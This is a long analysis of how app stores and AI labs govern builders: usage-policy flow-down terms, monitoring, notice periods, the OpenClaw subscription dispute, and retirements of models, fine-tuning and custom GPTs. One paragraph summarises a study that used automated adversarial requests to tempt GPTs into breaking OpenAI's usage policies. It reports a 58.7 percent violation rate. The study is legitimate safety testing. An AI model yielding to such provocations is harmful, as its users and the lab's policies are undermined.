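
Third-party app counts are also rough. Appfigures counted 1.64 million apps in Apple's store in spring 2025, whereas Apple reported 2.17 million for that year.

Android Central's *Google Play Store just lost a ton of apps* reports that the loss included 200,000 games, 160,700 education apps and 115,400 business apps. There is no published estimate of how many people used them, like the 3.3 percent for 2018, so it remains untested whether they were all junk, as what the rule banned might suggest.

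### Abandoned by the developer, but not by users

By itself, the date of an app's last update is a poor way for a store to identify abandoned products, even though it is the obvious one. Obelisk Club's *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026), a count by an app maker, covers 178,637 apps that appeared in Apple's top charts in any of 173 countries and regions from 9 October to 6 November 2026. Of these, 9.8 percent, or about 17,500, had gone more than three years without an update. People were still downloading them, although an app may not need many downloads to reach a chart in a small country.

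Browser extensions are even more neglected. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) used daily records of the store from July 2020 to February 2023. At the end of that period, 59.5 percent of the store's 124,094 extensions had never been updated. These averaged 1,974 users each, compared with 30,708 for the others. Together they still had roughly 146 million installations, about 9 percent of the total, so removing them all would have affected many people.

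Some of these extensions are simply finished, as the researchers acknowledge, but others are dangerous. The researchers followed 184 extensions in which a detection tool had found security holes in March 2021. Nearly two years later, 116 were still in the store, and 78 of those had received no update, so they must still have had the holes. That is 42 percent of the original 184, which the researchers round to half in their abstract. The figure is a minimum, because an update doesn't necessarily fix the holes.

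Nobody forced these developers to act, so the result shows what happens when a store leaves the decision to them. *An Empirical Study of JavaScript Inclusion Security Issues in Chrome Extensions* (2025) points out that developers have no incentive to withdraw abandoned extensions, and proposes that Google remove those with few users and no recent updates. Google did some of this indirectly in August 2026 when it removed Manifest V2 extensions, including any last updated in 2019, since those could only have used Manifest V2.

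Even active developers often leave old problems in place. Hsu and colleagues found that 21 percent of the extensions updated in 2022 or later contained a code library with a known security flaw, about the same share as among extensions last updated several years earlier. Many of these flaws can't be exploited inside an extension. But a store that exempts old products until their next update can't assume that the update will fix an old problem unless its submission check looks for that problem.

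Google's announcements about Manifest V3 didn't produce a visible rush of updates either. Developers updated between 200 and 600 extensions on an ordinary day, and the number didn't jump near any of the key dates. It passed 900 on each of two days in April 2022, when Google introduced badges for extensions that met certain standards. The badges probably accounted for fewer than 1,500 extra updates, which is tiny for a store of that size. The data end before Google disabled any extensions, so they show only how developers responded to distant deadlines.

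The share of extensions on V2 fell from 74 percent in February 2023 to 62 percent in July, even though Google's plan was on hold. Much of that drop could have happened without any developer converting an extension. An average of 3,775 extensions left the store each month and 2,687 joined, and every new extension had to use V3. If V2 and V3 extensions left at the same rate, turnover alone would have cut V2's share to about 66 percent. A store that tracks only the percentage of products meeting a new standard can easily mistake new products replacing old ones for developers updating theirs.

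*Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) identified 17,021 extensions that Google still listed and that were extremely similar to ones it had removed. Similarity doesn't prove a violation, but the study also found that Google often took months or years to remove extensions that did break its rules. Developers who comply promptly may therefore face competitors who haven't complied.

### Compliance on paper

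Products that stay in a store may meet a new rule without changing much. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By then, Apple had also begun requiring developers to fill in a privacy label listing the data each app collects. Both are store rules, although European law already required consent for most tracking.

For *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues downloaded two versions of each of 1,759 free apps from Apple's UK store, one from before the rules and one that the developer had updated since. They examined the code, then opened each app on a real iPhone for 30 seconds and recorded the data it sent. Some apps wouldn't run, leaving 1,685.

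| What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent out Apple's advertising identifier | 26.0% | None |
| Median number of tracking libraries in an app | 3 | 3 |
| Apps with at least one tracking library | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Average number of tracking domains an app contacted on opening | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent out the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |

The advertising identifier is a number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple's operating system issues it, so Apple could withhold it without developers' help. Half the apps still contained the code needed to read it, the same as before. Much less changed where compliance depended on developers.

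Nine apps used a service from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, to work out a substitute identifier from the phone's characteristics, a practice Apple forbids. The researchers told Apple in November 2021. When they checked again in February 2022, some apps were still fetching the identifier, and others had switched to a new address with extra encryption, so outsiders could no longer see what the apps were sending.

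The test makes Apple's rule look slightly stronger than it was. The researchers ran the old versions on a phone that allowed tracking and the new ones on a phone set to block it, so the fall to zero shows what happens when a user refuses tracking. They also couldn't include apps that hadn't been updated since the rules changed. Of the 12,000 apps they started with, 2,713 had left the store by October 2021, and the study doesn't establish why.

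The privacy labels were often wrong. In the study, 22 percent of apps were labeled as collecting no data, but four-fifths of those contained at least one tracking library, and more than two-thirds contacted a tracking company as soon as they opened. Developers often don't know what the libraries they use collect, so many of these labels were probably honest mistakes. That is a problem for any store that relies on developers' descriptions of their own products to decide who gets more time or who may keep a permission.

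The GDPR's effect on the apps that people could still get was mixed. Among new apps, the share asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50 to 44 percent, according to Janßen and colleagues, but part of that drop continued an earlier trend. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared about a million Android apps from 2017 with a million from early 2020 and found more tracking code in the later group, where the median app contained the addresses of 11 tracking servers, up from 9. Only a third of the 2017 apps were still on Google Play by then, so the increase came largely from a different set of apps, and an address in the code doesn't prove that the app used it.

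*The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) examined Android apps that had adopted the advertising industry's standard system for recording users' consent. It found that some still processed personal data without first getting the consent the law requires, and that games were the worst offenders. Google supplied the consent tool in about 90 percent of the apps, so it could probably correct more of them by changing that tool than regulators could by pursuing developers one at a time.

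## How usage policies bind builders, and how labs have changed them

An AI lab can simultaneously change almost every product that outside firms build on its hosted models, much as Google can change many Android apps through its consent tool. The lab also has a contract with the builder that covers what the builder's users do.

### From the lab to the builder to the user

If a housing charity uses OpenAI's API to build an assistant that helps tenants understand their leases, it accepts OpenAI's business terms, including its usage policy, which lists prohibited uses of the models. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, the charity must not break the policy or permit its users to break it. This is a flow-down term, a clause that makes a builder impose the lab's rules on the people who use its product. If a tenant gets the assistant to write threats to a landlord, OpenAI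 can hold the charity responsible, although the tenant has never dealt with OpenAI.

If the landlord sues OpenAI over the threats, the agreement also requires the charity to cover OpenAI's costs and damages. The agreement caps most claims between the two at what the charity paid in the previous 12 months, but that cap doesn't apply here. A charity that spends $500 a month on the API could therefore owe far more than the $6,000 it spends in a year.

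Anthropic has asked for less. An earlier version of its commercial terms required customers to make "reasonable efforts" to keep their users within the rules, and to cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information. A charity that told tenants the rules and blocked the one who broke them would probably have met that standard. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) is also meant to apply directly to end users of products that contain Claude, its model. But a tenant who has never seen the policy hasn't agreed to it, so in practice Anthropic can enforce the policy against the tenant only through the charity.

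Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), the builder chooses the safety settings and is responsible for them, though Google may require a review of an app that loosens them. Builders can't aim an app at people under 18 or use the models in clinical practice. For particular features, Google also requires builders to restrict what their users do. A builder whose app displays Google search results, for example, must stop its users from reselling them. For most unfinished products, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* likewise require the customer to ensure that its users only test the product and don't rely on it commercially.

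The builder of a custom GPT has a simpler contract but no less responsibility. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the builder solely responsible for the GPT's instructions, its connections to outside services (which OpenAI calls "actions"), and any output based on them. Builders who add actions must also follow OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025).

### What a lab can see

An app-store reviewer can open the whole app but doesn't see what people later do with it, whereas a lab receives every question and generates every answer with its model but may never look at the product built on that model.

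OpenAI's agreement lets it use customers' inputs and outputs to enforce its policies. Google logs paying builders' prompts and responses for a limited time to detect breaches. On its free service, human reviewers may read prompts and responses to improve Google's products. A lab's access to this data can also depend on who sells the model. Under March 2024 terms for customers who got Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic received data such as the volume of use, but not the content (Anthropic, 2024). The tenants' assistant could therefore be much harder for Anthropic to monitor if the charity bought access from Google instead of Anthropic.

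Some of the most important rules for builders concern things a lab can't learn even by reading every conversation, such as whether a solicitor checks the assistant's advice or whether the charity's website makes clear that tenants are talking to an AI. OpenAI prohibits tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but a tenant's question looks the same to OpenAI whether or not a professional is involved. A lab can ask the builder, but it would first need some reason to be suspicious.

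OpenAI can inspect a custom GPT more thoroughly, because it stores the instructions and the uploaded files. It doesn't run the services behind the GPT's actions, so it can't see what they do with users' data.

### From review to monitoring

OpenAI once had something close to a submission check for products built on its API. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that it didn't allow generators of tweets or Instagram posts. By March 2022 it had a process called App Review. That October it stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It said it would use automated and manual monitoring instead.

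Labs now do much of this monitoring with classifiers, programs that score requests or answers for signs of a breach. Anthropic also has safeguards that block some outputs as the model produces them. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end their access.

A lab can make a classifier stricter without changing the wording of its policy. The charity's assistant would then refuse questions it answered last week, with no announcement to explain why. In the terms used for app stores, this is reinterpretation, and it is harder to dispute than Apple's rejections because the builder may not be able to tell whether a new rule or a fault caused the refusals.

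When a lab closes an account, everything that depends on the account stops working immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Anthropic cut off a firm called Belo, leaving 60 employees without Claude. Belo got an email that cited a breach of the usage policy without identifying the rule, and it could respond only through a web form.

*Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites Anthropic's own figures for July to December 2025, when the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. About one appeal in thirty succeeded, the same rate as for appeals against removals from Apple's store in 2022. The figure is probably just as poor a guide to an honest builder's chances on appeal.

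### What the labs promise about changes

OpenAI reserves the right to remove any GPT "at any time for any reason without notice to you". By contrast, its May 2025 agreement with business customers requires at least 30 days' notice of a change that materially affects them, unless the change is legally required. OpenAI alone decides what is material, and other changes apply as soon as it posts them. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave. OpenAI issued a newer agreement in January 2026, and the five-day window is still in the text that ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* captured that August.

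The same agreement contains a form of grandfathering that app stores don't offer. Once a customer signs an order with OpenAI, later policy changes don't apply to that order unless the law requires them. A bank that signed a two-year order in September 2025 could therefore stay on that month's policies until it renews. The exemption doesn't cover services that OpenAI launches later, so the bank accepts the new rules for those when it first uses them. The charity, which signed up on a web page, has no such protection.

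This favours large customers, but there is a case for it. OpenAI knows who they are, and a bank may have spent a year getting its lawyers to approve its assistant. The case is weaker if the new rule addresses a serious harm, because a bank's assistant can affect millions of people.

Anthropic incorporates its usage policy into its commercial terms and reserves the right to update it. On its legal documents page, Anthropic promises to email people when it changes the policy. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of new prices and can suspend a customer for security or compliance reasons without owing anything for the interruption. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allow the company to end an individual's access for any reason on 30 days' written notice.

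Gemini builders also accept the general Google APIs Terms of Service, which contain Google's clause on changing its terms. In the 2021 version, changes don't apply retroactively and normally take effect at least 30 days after Google posts them, but Google can end anyone's access at any time. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* lists six versions of the Gemini terms dated 2025, two of them ten days apart.

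### Policy revisions from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI opened the GPT Store on 10 January 2024, about two months after it let people start making GPTs. That day it also published a usage policy with separate rules for GPTs, which banned those devoted to romantic companionship, among others. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, lists penalties ranging from warnings and limits on sharing to exclusion from the store. Existing GPTs got no grace period. Their builders could hardly have relied on a store that had just opened, though some had already shared their GPTs by link.

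There seems to be no published count of the GPTs OpenAI removed in those first weeks. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) still found "AI girlfriend" GPTs in the store after the ban, and noted that builders could avoid a banned word by using a synonym. OpenAI's current policy no longer mentions romantic companions.

A builder whose GPT OpenAI has restricted can edit it and try to share it again, or appeal. According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, the builder must cancel a pending appeal before editing the GPT, but may still be able to use it privately during the appeal. The page's paragraph on denied appeals repeats the one on approved appeals, apparently by mistake, so it doesn't explain what happens after a denial. A successful appeal doesn't guarantee a return to the store, because OpenAI has restricted publishing from personal accounts as it prepares to retire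 custom GPTs.

Anthropic announced its next major revision on 15 August 2025, and it took effect on 15 September. According to *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic added a section on hacking and published guidance on agents, but it also narrowed its broad ban on campaign and lobbying content to deception, disruption and the targeting of voters.

Anthropic also limited its extra requirements for high-risk uses, such as legal and financial ones, to products whose output reaches consumers. The tenants' assistant would therefore need human oversight and a notice that it is an AI, but a tool that law firms use internally would not. A builder who had added these safeguards to a business tool could now remove them.

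On 29 October 2025, OpenAI replaced its separate rules for different services with a single set. Builders had some chance to prepare, since a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) printed on 3 October already has the same list of prohibited uses. The rule on licensed advice attracted the most attention. Some news reports said it meant ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, but Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, replied that ChatGPT's behaviour hadn't changed. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson's advice to businesses, compared the revision with Anthropic's from August, since both emphasised human oversight in sensitive fields.

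In autumn 2026 both labs revised their policies again. Anthropic gave 35 days' notice, from 8 October to 12 November, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. The company had caught propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Several parts of its policy already prohibited this, and Anthropic gathered those rules into one section. It also added controls on using Claude to take physical actions autonomously. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that some rules became looser. Political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, and journalism is no longer on the high-risk list.

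Headlines focused on a new rule against sustained, groundless abuse of Claude. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, Cornelißen (2026) considers this the least important change for teams that build products, but warns them not to dismiss the clarifications. Once a rule is explicit, a team's customers or its own company's lawyers can quote it.

OpenAI announced its revision on 21 October and applied it from 20 November. It also described most of the changes as clarifications, but one of them matters a great deal for agents. The 2025 policy prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" in areas such as housing and credit without human review. The new policy replaces "decisions" with "actions", which include transactions and submissions. Suppose the charity's assistant files repair complaints with the city council on tenants' behalf. Under the 2025 policy, the charity could have argued that the tenant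 made the decision and the assistant only sent the form. Now a person has to review the complaint before it goes out if it materially affects the tenant's housing.

OpenAI also tightened the wording of its ban on using its models to train competing ones. The ban now expressly covers outputs that a builder saved for another purpose and later supplies for training. It has no exception for outputs that predate the revision, so a firm with three years of chat logs can't sell them to a rival lab for training. Keeping the logs doesn't break the rule, and OpenAI's contract already barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models.

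Only one requirement for private businesses is wholly new. Companies like OpenRouter, which give other people direct access to models, must now get OpenAI's review and approval first, while a firm that only uses a model inside its own product doesn't. OpenAI has brought back a submission check for one kind of builder, four years after dropping registration. Existing services had 30 days, and OpenAI's public notice set no time limit for its own answer. Google's rules on text messages caused trouble in 2018 partly because the review used up the time developers had to comply.

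In its advance notice, *We’re updating our Usage Policies*, OpenAI promised that the old version would apply until 20 November and that express permissions in existing agreements would continue. So a company with a negotiated right to do something the new policy forbids can keep doing it.

### The dispute over outside agent tools

Usage policies control what builders do with a model. Labs can also change who gets the model, through which product and at what price, and they have done this with much less warning than they give for policy changes.

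Windsurf, a coding tool, relied heavily on Claude. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power. Nobody accused Windsurf of breaking a rule. Its users could still enter their own Claude API keys. Windsurf regained full access after the OpenAI deal collapsed and the AI company Cognition bought the company.

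The next dispute affected individual subscribers. Anthropic sells Claude in two main ways. Businesses and developers pay for each request through the API, while individuals pay a flat monthly fee for Claude's apps, including its coding agent, Claude Code. The flat fee is much cheaper for heavy users. Makers of outside agents noticed that their software could also use a subscriber's login.

One of these agents was OpenClaw, which runs commands and manages tasks for its user. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. OpenCode, an outside coding agent, also used subscription logins. AI Hackers' *Anthropic ToS changes 2025* dates the first block to 9 January 2026, when Anthropic began stopping outside tools that posed as Claude Code.

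Anthropic changed the documentation for Claude Code on 18 February, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. Anthropic's terms now expressly prohibited using a login from a Free, Pro or Max plan in any other product, and developers couldn't run their products on their customers' subscriptions. After an outcry, Anthropic said "nothing changes around how customers have been using their account". According to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, Anthropic allowed people to experiment for themselves but required them to use an API key to build a business.

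Anthropic had some basis for calling this a clarification, because its consumer terms had long prohibited automated access without an API key unless Anthropic gave explicit permission. But Anthropic also offered the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude Code, and developers had used it to make products that ran on subscriptions. In a comment that Engineer's Codex reproduces, one developer wished to "have the last two months of my life back".

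Then, in early April, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, announced that subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw and similar tools. The change took effect about a day later, on 4 April, though The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* gives the 5th. People could still use the tools with their Claude login, but had to buy extra usage or pay through the API. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit equal to a month's fee and offered discounts on extra usage and full refunds.

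Cherny cited capacity, writing that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns" of these tools and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. A small number of agents can make a flat price unworkable. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each pay $100 a month, and an ordinary one uses $60 worth of computing. If ten of them run agents day and night at a cost of $3,000 each, serving everyone costs $89,400, which the $100,000 in fees still covers. With twenty, the cost rises to $118,800, which is more than the fees.

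That explains a limit on heavy use, but not why the limit should depend on whose software someone runs. Claude Code can also work through the night, and Anthropic already capped each subscriber's use. A better argument for treating the tools differently is that some used more computing for the same work. The Decoder reports that Cherny contributed code that made OpenClaw reuse text Claude had already processed, which lowers the cost. This suggests that the waste was real, but also that Anthropic could have set an efficiency standard and given the tools a month to meet it.

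Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product and then shutting out the open-source original. He and the investor Dave Morin had tried to dissuade Anthropic but got only a one-week delay. He was hardly neutral, since he had joined OpenAI by then and Anthropic had earlier made him rename his software. Still, Anthropic was restricting products that competed with its own, as Apple did with parental-control apps, and it had chosen a remedy that helped its own product.

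VentureBeat reported that Google had taken a similar step in February, cutting off people who were running OpenClaw through their subscriptions to Antigravity, its coding tool. Mohan, who had moved from Windsurf to Google, defended the decision, saying the extra traffic was harming the service for everyone else. He acknowledged that some of those users hadn't known they were breaking the terms.

OpenAI kept supporting OpenClaw when Anthropic stopped, and by the autumn it had built a formal way for outside software to use a subscription. According to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, some partner apps can ask to use the usage included in a person's ChatGPT plan, and the person can set a limit. The first companies to offer the sign-in include Notion, GitLab and Vercel.

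This answers much of the capacity argument, because a user's agents can use only as much of a fixed allowance as the user permits. But OpenAI launched it with a limited set of partners, and other developers have to fill in a form to express interest. OpenAI can also change its mind. When The Decoder asked whether OpenAI could hold its prices under a similar surge in demand, Steinberger answered, "We're working on it."

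| Change | Notice | Treatment of existing builders and users |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for GPTs (OpenAI, January 2024) | None | Applied at once |
| Usage policy (Anthropic, September 2025) | 31 days | Applied to all, with some rules loosened |
| Usage policy (OpenAI, October 2025) | Text online at least 26 days before | Signed orders could stay on older policies |
| Windsurf's supply (Anthropic, June 2025) | Less than five days | Users could bring their own API keys |
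| Block on disguised tools (Anthropic, January 2026) | None | The tools' subscription logins stopped working |
| Subscription cover for outside tools (Anthropic, April 2026) | About a day | Credit of a month's fee, discounts and refunds |
| Usage policy (Anthropic, November 2026) | 35 days | Applied to all, with some rules loosened |
| Usage policy (OpenAI, November 2026) | 30 days | Express permissions in existing agreements continue |

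In the last two years, both labs have given builders about a month to adapt to changes in policy wording, many of which required no work. When Anthropic cut off the model access that a product depended on, builders got days at most. Its January block is the easiest to defend, since tools disguised as Claude Code are like apps that hide a feature from reviewers. The April change is harder to defend, because the tools were well known by then and the problem had been building for months.

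### Do listed GPTs follow the rules?

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 GPTs from OpenAI's store with a program that wrote requests meant to tempt each one into breaking OpenAI's usage policies. A language model then judged whether the answers broke them. The researchers found signs of violations in 58.7 percent of the GPTs, or about 459. The model's judgments were reliable when checked against human labels.

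That rate doesn't apply to the whole store, because the researchers chose GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, where violations are likely, and tried to provoke violations. A GPT that writes an essay when pressed may never do so for its ordinary users. More popular GPTs did no better than obscure ones, so popularity isn't a sign that a GPT is safe.

Their most useful finding for store owners is that most violations came from the underlying model, not from the builder's instructions. A reviewer who approves a GPT because its instructions look harmless will miss these violations. The lab could correct them all by changing the model, but a new model could also introduce violations into GPTs that had already passed review.

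Studies of GPTs' actions found problems that tests of their answers would miss. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 actions. Nearly half the actions collected at least five kinds of data, and a few collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibits. Only 5.8 percent clearly disclosed what they collected. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examined 170 medical GPTs with actions and found privacy policies that opened for only 73 (43 percent). Seven GPTs linked to an unrelated policy. Some of the missing pages may have worked when the builders published the GPTs.

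A single review would be inadequate even if nothing changed afterward. If a GPT breaks a rule in one conversation out of 50, a reviewer who tries ten conversations has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no violation. At 1,000 conversations a day, that GPT would break the rule about 20 times daily. The lab has a better option than an app store because the conversations take place on its own servers. Whenever it changes the model, it can rerun a test like Rodriguez's on every listed GPT before users get the new version.

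## Retirement of models, fine-tuning and custom GPTs

When a lab retires a hosted model, every product that calls it stops working or moves to a different model, even if its builder followed every rule. A builder who breaks a usage policy can often fix the product, but no change to the product can keep a retired model available.

Suppose the housing charity built its tenants' assistant on GPT-5 in late 2025. Through the API it could choose a snapshot, a dated version of the model that OpenAI leaves unchanged, so the assistant would behave much the same from month to month. But OpenAI's list of API retirements, *Deprecations*, gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-5 snapshot. An app that still requests it will then get errors, as Blanco (2026) explains in *Retiro de GPT personalizados*.

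The newer model is usually better, but the charity still needs to find any new mistakes it makes before tenants do. For example, if the charity tests both models on 1,000 questions from tenants, and the old one answers 940 correctly and the new one 955, the new model may have corrected 35 old mistakes and made 20 new ones.

### How much notice the labs promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those for coding or deep research. It may retire preview models on much shorter notice, and gives two weeks as an example, not a minimum. If safety or compliance requires faster retirement, OpenAI promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible, and it alone decides when that exception applies.

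OpenAI makes these promises in its documentation, which it can edit, but it has kept to them in its recent shutdown dates. GPT-5 and o3 snapshots got 183 days' notice, and a group of specialised models got 92. Some customers may also be able to keep a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for their use. A small charity could not afford this, but the exemption is easy to defend because the customer pays to keep the old model running.

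Anthropic promised less notice in 2025, at 60 days for publicly released models. That August it gave users of Claude Sonnet 3.5 about ten weeks. In November it also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring an old model back, but the promise gives builders no right to use one.

In 2025, Google's cloud service listed a retirement date for each stable Gemini model, at first usually a year after release. This helps a builder who adopts the model at launch, but someone who adopts it ten months later has two months left unless Google postpones the date. OpenAI's promise gives every customer the same minimum time.

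Six months is a fair amount of time to switch models once, but builders can have to switch again soon after. OpenAI retired the API model chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026 and recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as its replacement. On 22 April it announced that it would retire the replacement too, and it did so on 23 July. A builder who switched on the last possible day had 64 days before the next notice.

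OpenAI also retires the tools around its models. It scheduled Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents that it launched in October 2025, to shut down on 30 November 2026. Evals, its platform for testing how well a model does a task, was due to shut down the same day, with customers' existing tests becoming read-only on 31 October. Customers who used Evals to compare GPT-5 with a replacement therefore had to finish 41 days before the GPT-5 shutdown or set up their tests elsewhere.

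### The staged end of fine-tuning

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning more gradually. On 7 May 2026 it closed training to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it closed training to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, eight months after the announcement. Customers can keep using the models they have trained until OpenAI retires the base model, the general model that was fine-tuned.

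This form of grandfathering is well designed because the people who have invested least lose access first. Newcomers have built nothing on the service, while active customers may need to retrain their models as their products change. Recent use is also a better test of reliance than account age, the criterion Google Play uses for its testing rule.

The 60-day test still gives some wrong results. A university that runs its fine-tuned model only during autumn admissions would have failed the test in July. A firm that had nearly forgotten its model could have passed by sending the model a single request in June.

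The bigger weakness is that some customers will be unable to train a replacement through the self-serve platform when OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several smaller models. Customers who lost one of those in October still had until January to train another on any newer model that OpenAI offered for fine-tuning. A customer whose base model lasts until 2028 keeps its product for longer but will not have that option.

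OpenAI recommends general models as replacements for the fine-tuned models it is removing. These may well be more capable, but they haven't learned from the customer's examples, so the customer may have to include some in every request. If that adds 3,000 tokens (pieces of text, mostly shorter than a word) to each of 200,000 requests a month, the customer sends 600 million more tokens, which would cost an extra $600 a month at $1 per million.

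The customer keeps its training examples and could use them to fine-tune an open-weight model. Nobody could retire that model, but the customer would have to run it or pay someone else to.

### GPT-4o in ChatGPT and in custom GPTs

The notice periods for the API don't cover ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after complaints. According to TechBriefly (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice.

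OpenAI acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating. It said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and that retiring models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure may also exclude people who used the model through a custom GPT without choosing it themselves.

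Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A company with dozens of GPTs needed that time to test them on another model, but so did an individual whose public GPT had thousands of users. OpenAI based the extension on the type of customer rather than on how many people relied on the GPT.

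When the exemption ended, OpenAI moved the remaining GPTs to the closest GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 model. The automatic switch saved builders from a sudden outage, but those who missed the announcement would have noticed the change only if the answers got worse.

### From plugins to GPTs, and back to plugins

Developers of ChatGPT add-ons have had to switch formats as well as models. OpenAI launched its first plugins in March 2023, including ones from Expedia and Instacart. Developers wrote plugins as separate programs and connected them to ChatGPT. That November, OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, which can be built without code, and removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen. Just before Christmas, it emailed plugin developers to suggest turning their plugins into GPTs.

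Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* reports that many developers preferred plugins, which could do more than GPTs. OpenAI's head of developer relations replied that plugins weren't "going away yet". On 19 March 2024, about three months after the email, OpenAI stopped people from starting new conversations with plugins, and on 9 April it ended the existing ones. OpenAI said GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*.

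OpenAI now wants builders of custom GPTs to move to plugins, which share little except the name with the earlier ChatGPT plugins. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Discontinuing Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) describes a plugin as a package that can contain skills (written instructions for a repeatable task), reference files and connections to outside services. Plugins work in both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

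Individuals lost the ability to make GPTs first. By 18 August 2026, personal accounts could no longer create or publish them, according to a help page quoted in the forum post *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). OpenAI told Enterprise customers about the full retirement on 11 September.

OpenAI originally planned to end the creation of new GPTs in affected Enterprise workspaces on 25 September, according to Pickaxe, which sells its own tools for building assistants. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* give the actual date as 26 October. OpenAI didn't move the retirement date, so a team that built a new GPT on 25 October would have had 47 days to use it.

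OpenAI has scheduled the retirement for 11 December 2026, and the transition covers every ChatGPT plan. Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have longer, as do Enterprise workspaces whose deferral requests OpenAI has approved. In early November their deadline was 11 February 2027. By 4 December OpenAI had moved it to 28 February, according to Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*.

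| What OpenAI retired or plans to retire | Notice | Who got longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 15 days | Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, for seven weeks, in custom GPTs only |
| Specialised API models, July 2026 | 92 days | Possibly buyers of dedicated capacity |
| GPT-5 and o3 snapshots in the API | 183 days | Possibly buyers of dedicated capacity |
| New fine-tuning jobs | None for newcomers, 56 days for inactive customers | Active customers, who got 244 days |
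| Custom GPTs | 91 days from the Enterprise notice | FedRAMP workspaces and those with approved deferrals, who have 170 days |
| Assistants API, an interface for building assistants | One year | Nobody |

OpenAI gave most GPT builders about half the notice it gave API customers using GPT-5, although switching to a new format can take more work than switching to a new model.

### What moves and what the builder must rebuild

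Builders can migrate a GPT to a plugin from their list of GPTs, if their account has the option. *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026) lists what happens to each part of a GPT, based on OpenAI's instructions.

| Part of the GPT | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Instructions | They become a skill in the plugin |
| Uploaded files | They become the plugin's reference files |
| Connected apps | They move to the plugin |
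| Drafts and unpublished edits | They don't move, because OpenAI copies the last published version |
| Custom actions | The builder must rebuild them |
| Choice of model | It doesn't move |
| Sharing settings and public link | They don't move, and the new plugin starts out private |
| Past conversations | They stay in each user's ChatGPT history |

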